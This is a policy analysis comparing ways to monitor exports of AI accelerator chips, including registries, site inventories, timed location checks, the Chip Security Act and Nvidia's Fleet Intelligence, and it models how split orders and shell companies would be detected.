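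The main drawback of reporting shipments in groups is delay. Servers that left the United States in April 2025 would have appeared in a report due on 29 August, the same month the Super Micro defendants allegedly showed replicas to the manufacturer's auditors. A customs officer who found undeclared chips in a truck also could not call the missing report a breach until the deadline passed. Monthly reports from the 300 companies, like those BIS now requires for American buyers in five countries, would shorten the wait to a few weeks and produce 3,600 filings a year. Thieves who obtained the monthly reports would still get them too late to make much use of them.

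### One notice for a year of similar shipments

Exporters of hazardous waste can cover up to 12 months of shipments with a single "general notification" under Article 6 of the Basel Convention, the treaty on moving such waste between countries. The waste must have the same physical and chemical characteristics each time, go to the same disposer, and pass through the same customs offices. Each shipment still travels with a movement document that everyone who takes charge of the waste must sign. The disposer then confirms receipt to the exporter and to the exporting country's authority.

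The Basel procedure is stricter than advance notice because the importing country must consent in writing, but grouping shipments would work just as well without consent. For example, a server plant in Guadalajara could give one notice in May that it will send up to 500 racks to a named data center in Texas, through one border crossing, before the end of the year.

Grouping would help large suppliers most. If each of the 200 large buyers has two suppliers, 400 general notices would replace 7,500 separate ones. Small buyers place too few orders to gain as much. If there are 9,600 pairs of small buyers and suppliers, their notices would fall from 37,500 to 9,600. Large and small buyers together would then account for 10,000 notices.

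The authority would no longer know the date and size of each load, so it would face the drawbacks of a two-week date window all year. The Basel Convention partly addresses this by letting governments require exact quantities or periodic lists as a condition of consent. For chips, the supplier could deduct each load from the 500 racks and give exact dates only for the loads that inspectors want to see.

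### Approving the buyer or a yearly plan

Since 2007 BIS has run a Validated End-User program, in which it vets a foreign buyer once and then lets that buyer receive approved goods without separate licences. The buyer must accept visits by American officials. Samsung and SK Hynix, the South Korean memory makers, used the program to supply their factories in China with American chipmaking tools.

In August 2025 BIS withdrew the two companies' approvals, effective at the end of the year. It expected to receive about 1,000 more licence applications a year as a result. At the end of December, Reuters reported that the United States had instead given each company a licence covering its tool shipments for 2026. The companies kept their supplies, and the American government gained a chance to review the shipments every year.

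Similarly, a cloud company could submit a plan in December for the following year, covering 20,000 accelerators and naming the sites where it will install them. If each of the 8,000 buyers filed one plan, most of the benefit would come from the 200 large buyers, whose plans would cover 90% of the chips.

Factories can forecast how many tools they will need better than cloud companies can forecast how many chips they will need. A cloud company that needs 26,000 accelerators instead of the 20,000 in its plan would have to amend the plan, and one that expects this will ask for 30,000 at the start. The authority then knows only the maximum number the company might receive. Unless the sellers also report deliveries, officials have nothing to compare with the plan, and a buyer could receive 20,000 chips and pass on 5,000 of them undetected.

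### A registry of chips

In a chip registry, the manufacturer enters each accelerator's serial number when the chip leaves the packaging plant. Every later owner records the sale, and the last one records the chip's destruction. Officials who find an accelerator in the wrong place can then look up its last registered owner. They can't do this with the monthly BIS reports, which contain no serial numbers.

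The European Union has a similar registry for prescription medicines. Since 2019 manufacturers have printed a unique code on most packs and uploaded it to a shared system. A pharmacist scans the pack before handing it over, and the system raises an alert if the code is unknown or someone has already used it. The system handles billions of packs, so the 8.6 million accelerators estimated for 2025 would not strain a database. But it mainly checks packs at the manufacturer and the pharmacy. A chip registry would also have to record the owners in between, including the small dealers who resell old servers.

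If the 300 senders uploaded their sales monthly, the registry would receive 3,600 files with 6 million chip records. Repairs would add more.

A registry entry shows only what the owner has reported about who has the chip. If a dealer in Singapore sells 16 chips for cash and reports nothing, the registry will still list the dealer as their owner. To discover the sale, someone has to ask the dealer to produce the chips.

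The registry would also become the central file that companies fear. Officials could let a seller check a single serial number, for example to avoid buying stolen chips, but not search by owner.

### Counting chips at declared sites

The IAEA already checks nuclear plants' stocks against their records. Operators periodically count what they hold, usually once a year, and inspectors verify the count. For accelerators the comparison would be:

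expected chips = last count + received − sent away − scrapped

A data center that had 20,000 accelerators at its last count, received 7,200, returned 400 faulty ones and scrapped 100 should now have 26,700. Inspectors can check a random sample instead of testing them all. If 5% are missing or fake, the chance that a sample of *n* chips includes none of them is about 0.95^n. For 59 chips, that chance is just under 5%, so inspectors would find at least one problem 95% of the time. If only 1% are missing or fake, inspectors need to sample 299 chips for the same confidence.

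The inspectors would have to choose the serial numbers themselves, on the day, and read them electronically, as the Super Micro replicas showed.

If each large buyer has five sites and each small one has one, the authority would receive 8,800 inventories a year. It would visit far fewer sites than that, but each owner would know that a visit was possible. Inventories don't help officials stop a shipment, and they don't reveal an undeclared warehouse. To detect one, the authority must compare the declared stocks with the number of chips made or imported.

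The investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore data-center company, illustrates the questions an inventory could answer. C4ADS, a nonprofit research group, linked the company to $4.6 billion of hardware purchases, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. In April 2026 Megaspeed's landlord in Malaysia ended its contract and gave 68.4 megawatts of capacity to another customer. At about ten kilowatts per eight-chip server, that is enough power for some 55,000 accelerators, and any installed there would have had to be moved. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said his company had counted every one of its GPUs there. A dated inventory with serial numbers would let a government check his statement.

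### Timing a chip's replies

Inspectors visit a few times a year at most, whereas software can check a chip's location every week. In a delay-based check, a trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back. The landmark times the exchange. Since no signal travels faster than light:

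greatest possible distance = speed of light × reply time ÷ 2

Light covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip can be at most 150 kilometres away for each millisecond its reply takes to arrive. Signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of that speed, and chips need time to sign their replies, so the real distance is normally well below the limit.

If a server in Johor, in southern Malaysia, replies to a landmark in Singapore within two milliseconds, it must be within 300 kilometres of that landmark. A reply from the Chinese island province of Hainan, about 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, would take at least 13 milliseconds, so the server is not in China.

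A smuggler can delay a reply but can't make it arrive sooner. Placing a computer near the landmark to forward messages to Hainan doesn't help, because the messages still have to travel there and back. Copying the chip's secret key onto a computer in Singapore would defeat the check, so the chip must protect that key from its owner.

A slow reply shows much less about a chip's location than a fast one. A busy network can add 20 milliseconds, which makes a chip in Johor look as if it could be in China. To limit the effect of such delays, the landmark can repeat the test and keep the fastest result. The method is also weaker near a border. Hanoi is roughly 150 kilometres from China, so a chip there would have to answer a landmark in the same city in about one millisecond to rule out China. A chip that is switched off, in storage or cut off from the internet doesn't answer at all.

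Checking 6 million chips once a week would produce 312 million replies a year. Officials would need to look only at the failures, but if even 0.1% of chips failed in a given week, there would be 6,000 to explain.

### The Chip Security Act

Congress is close to requiring some form of tracking for American chips. The Chip Security Act grew out of a House select committee's report that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, had used restricted Nvidia chips, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. Supporters also presented tracking as a way to relax controls. The original bill text, published by Representative Huizenga's office as *Chip Security Act* (2025), suggested that tracking could allow larger and simpler shipments to more countries.

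MeriTalk's *Sen. Cotton Introduces Bill to Safeguard Advanced AI Chips* describes a Senate version from May 2025 that would have given companies six months to put location verification on controlled chips. Representative Bill Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, proposed for the House defence bill on 28 June 2026, is slower and more flexible. It would give the Commerce Department 210 days to recommend tracking methods to Congress, 270 days to propose regulations and a year to issue a final rule. If it became law at the end of December 2026, the final rule would be due at the end of 2027.

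Commerce could accept any of these methods, and could set different requirements for different regions and companies:

- periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's site
- periodic statements by an American company, or another company Commerce considers reliable, that all its chips are accounted for
- timed replies to a trusted landmark server
- another method that shows with "significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip.

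A US-based cloud company might therefore never have to install location software in its Malaysian data center. It could instead certify its stock of chips, provided it keeps continuous control of them, including their repair and disposal.

Commerce could also keep a record of each exported chip's location and current user, and demand this information from anyone who makes, sells or ships the chip. The record would in effect be a chip registry, which the text permits but does not require. The secrecy rules in section 1761(h) would apply, as would the exception that let a House committee publish Nvidia's and AMD's licence applications.

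The requirements would not cover chips inside the United States or products neither designed nor marketed for data centers, which leaves out most workstation cards. TSMC would have no obligations for chips it makes to other companies' designs. The text also doesn't direct Commerce to require software that stops a chip from working outside an approved area, a kill switch, or any change to the hardware for location checks.

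Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, criticises the version of the bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in March. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that "periodic" inspections need not be random, so a company could remove incriminating equipment before inspectors arrive. The Super Micro allegations support that objection. Rehman also wants a compulsory registry, because a future treaty could use its records.

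The June text is also softer than the March passages that Rehman quotes. In March the final rule had to require companies to tell BIS when a check failed to confirm that a chip had stayed out of China or another country of concern, but in June it only "may" do so. If Commerce left that duty out, companies could run the checks without having to report the failures to BIS.

The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimated that the March version would cost the government $12 million from 2026 to 2031, if Congress provided the money. At $200,000 per employee per year, that would pay for about 12 people for five years, compared with the 60 inspectors in the earlier example. Companies would therefore have to do most of the checking.

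The committee approved the bill by 42 votes to none, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* (2025). The Korea Times reported that by November the Senate's version of the defence bill included it, although the Trump administration had not endorsed it. On 3 December Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval the negotiators needed. People familiar with the talks told Eastland that the chip bills had changed little. The leaders had not yet released the final text, which could still differ from Huizenga's bill on points such as the registry.

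### The industry's objections and Nvidia's software

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies, called the tracking methods "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Townhall. The former congressman writing there adds that the bill would raise costs and uncertainty, and he worries about losing customers to Chinese suppliers. Huizenga's text partly addresses that worry by letting Commerce waive the requirements if they placed an undue burden on American competitiveness and enough foreign chips were available without such requirements. Commerce would have to give Congress 30 days' notice and figures to justify the waiver.

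The claim that tracking may be infeasible has become harder to defend. Newsroom America relays a report by *MIT Technology Review* that Nvidia privately told Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, that the bill's tracking was technically doable. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software, which monitors GPUs in data centers, is better evidence. Nvidia announced it as an optional service in December 2025, then announced on 30 November 2026 that it would require the software for neoclouds (companies whose main business is renting out accelerators) outside the United States.

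A small program that the customer installs on its servers collects data about the GPUs and sends it to a cloud service run by Nvidia. According to Nvidia, the service keeps an inventory and uses cryptography to verify the integrity of the GPUs. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that the software supports Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips but offers the cryptographic check only for the last two. Proof of identity would therefore be weaker for the H100 and H200, which are Hopper chips and among those smugglers have sought.

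Fleet Intelligence can't switch a GPU off. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, considered the optional version unlikely to stop smuggling because operators could decline it. Making it compulsory for neoclouds removes that choice for them, but the requirement still wouldn't cover a university, a drug company or a shell company that claims to be either.

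Nvidia had already begun to use commercial pressure in Southeast Asia. Cloud providers there reportedly had to enrol to get official partner status, which brings preferred access to chips. Tom's Hardware noted that Nvidia did not automatically receive location data from every customer using the software. The November announcement describes a tool that customers use to verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits. Officials may get good information from such a tool when they request it, but it does not alert them when a rack moves.

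Nvidia has not given a starting date or explained how it will check locations during audits, according to TecnoAndroid. It has not announced penalties either, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. Nvidia's strongest penalty is probably to stop selling to a customer, which hurts a growing cloud company much more than a smuggler who already has the chips.

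The software covered just over 100,000 GPUs at the time of the announcement, equal to about 3% of the packages Nvidia shipped in the first nine months of 2025. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the tool is free, so price need not limit its adoption. This deployment shows that location software can run at that scale for customers who cooperate, but not how it performs when an owner tampers with it.

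### What proposals for AI treaties ask for

Researchers who have designed AI treaties also focus more on where chips are and what they compute than on when they are shipped. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed a directory of chip owners so that inspectors could find a random sample of chips. The chips would save occasional snapshots of the models they were training, and the owner would have to show that its declared training runs accounted for those snapshots. Inspectors would miss any chip that wasn't in the directory, so Shavit wanted to track chips from the factories that make them.

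*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Mauricio Baker and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent layers of verification. One uses security features built into the chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programs. If one layer fails, another may still reveal a violation. Some of the technology doesn't exist yet or has had little testing.

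*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart (2024), argues that governments could often use physical inspections of data centers until better technology is available. This makes site inventories attractive for an early treaty, since inspectors can count chips without waiting for new hardware.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns for a halt to the development of superintelligent AI, published a draft agreement in 2025. The agreement would require countries to move any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s into declared facilities, and to monitor new chips from production to installation. A university with two eight-chip H100 servers would be exactly at the limit. Such a low threshold would create many small sites to inspect unless governments merged them. But once the chips were in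 a few monitored buildings, later shipments would be rare enough for someone to watch each one.

### Reports produced by each scheme

The table applies each method to the same 6 million chips and counts one side's reports. For location checks, it counts the chips' replies.

| Scheme | Reports a year | Inspection in transit | Matching | Unannounced shipment is a breach | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
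| Notice of every consignment | 45,000 | Yes | Yes, if the buyer reports too | Yes | Yes |
| Quarterly government reports | 80 | No | Yes, if they list each shipment | Only after the deadline | Yes, but written afterwards |
| General notice for a year | 10,000 | Only if the sender adds dates | Yes, if the buyer confirms each load | Yes, if outside the notice | Weak on dates |
| Yearly plan for each buyer | 8,000 | No | No | Yes, if outside the plan | Only of the maximum |
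| Registry with monthly updates | 3,600 files | No | Yes, by serial number | Only after the deadline | Yes, for each chip |
| Yearly site inventories | 8,800 | No | Against sales reports | No | Of stocks |
| Weekly location checks | 312 million automatic replies | No | No | No | Of places after delivery |

Of these methods, only notices with dates let inspectors watch the packing or unpacking. The last two don't deal with shipments at all, but they can reveal that a chip has disappeared since it was honestly reported, which even perfect notices can't do.

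### A mixed scheme

An authority could still require advance notice of large shipments, accept monthly reports for the rest and use a registry for both. Suppose notice were required for shipments of at least 1.6 million TPP, which is equivalent to 101 H100s and half the threshold in the Diffusion Rule. A single rack of GB200 chips would need notice, but two eight-chip servers would not, even with the most powerful chips in the earlier table.

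For a large consignment, the seller sends the notice and a file of serial numbers. Inspectors check some of these consignments, and the buyer scans the chips on arrival. For a small consignment, the seller ships at once and lists the sale on the first business day of the next month. For example, if a university in Chile orders two servers from a distributor in Miami, the university scans the 16 chips when it installs them, and the registry records it as the new owner. If no scan arrives within a month, someone asks why.

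The 7,500 large consignments and 300 companies' monthly reports (3,600 a year) come to 11,100 filings, about a quarter of the 45,000. Buyers of small orders would still make 37,500 confirmations, because grouping five deliveries a year saves them little work. Officials would read only the confirmations that didn't match, which would lead to about 2,200 queries at the 5.8% error rate assumed earlier.

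The saving disappears if large buyers' racks travel one at a time, because each of the 75,000 racks would then need its own notice. To avoid this, the authority could let one notice cover a week's deliveries from one plant to one site. If each of the large buyers' 1,000 sites received racks from one plant in ten weeks of the year, their deliveries would require 10,000 notices.

In the earlier example, inspectors made 750 visits to small consignments. Without advance notice of those consignments, they could instead visit 750 of the 7,800 small buyers, nearly one in ten, and ask to see the registered chips running.

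### Splitting an order

A smuggler who wants 10,000 H100s could split the order into 105 consignments of 96 chips, each just below the notice threshold, and send them to one company over a year. Monthly reports wouldn't stop the first few consignments. But at two consignments a week, the authority's first monthly total would show that a small buyer had received about 860 chips.

The authority could automatically require advance notice of every consignment, however small, once a buyer's purchases in 12 months pass 500 H100s' worth of computing power, or 7.9 million TPP. The sixth consignment would cross that limit. The nuclear rules guard against split shipments in a similar way, over three months, but there one government adds up its own country's exports. The smuggler could buy from ten sellers in five countries, none of whom would know about the others, so the total has to come from the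 registry.

Monthly updates are too slow to catch a smuggler, who could take all 105 consignments in the first three weeks. Sellers would therefore have to query the registry before each small shipment. The answer need only be "ship" or "give notice", so a seller would learn at most that the buyer is near or above the limit. The query brings back a short form of advance notice for small orders, but a computer can answer it in seconds, and it need not include a route or departure time that thieves could use.

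The smuggler can then send 400 chips to each of 25 shell companies. Every consignment and every company's total is below the limit, so adding up each recipient's shipments doesn't reveal the scheme. Analysts might still notice that several companies share an owner, an address or a bank account. A careful smuggler would avoid such links, but would find it harder to give each company a plausible place to run its chips. At eight chips per server, 400 chips fill 50 servers, which need about half a megawatt, far more than an ordinary office can supply.

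If inspectors visit 750 of the 7,800 small buyers at random, the chance that they visit at least one of the 25 shell companies is about 92%. If they recognise only half of the shells they visit, the chance that they identify at least one falls to 71%. Lowering the yearly limit to 100 chips would force the smuggler to set up at least 100 companies, and inspectors would almost certainly visit several of them. The lower limit would also require notices from many honest buyers, since the average small buyer in the example takes 77 chips a year.

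Location checks would narrow the search after delivery. If 1% of legitimately owned chips failed a check in a given week, an honest company with 400 chips would have about four failures. A shell company that had sent its 400 chips to China would have 400 failures, so inspectors could visit that company first. By then the smuggler might have all 10,000 chips, but would need new companies, and sellers willing to supply them, for the next order.
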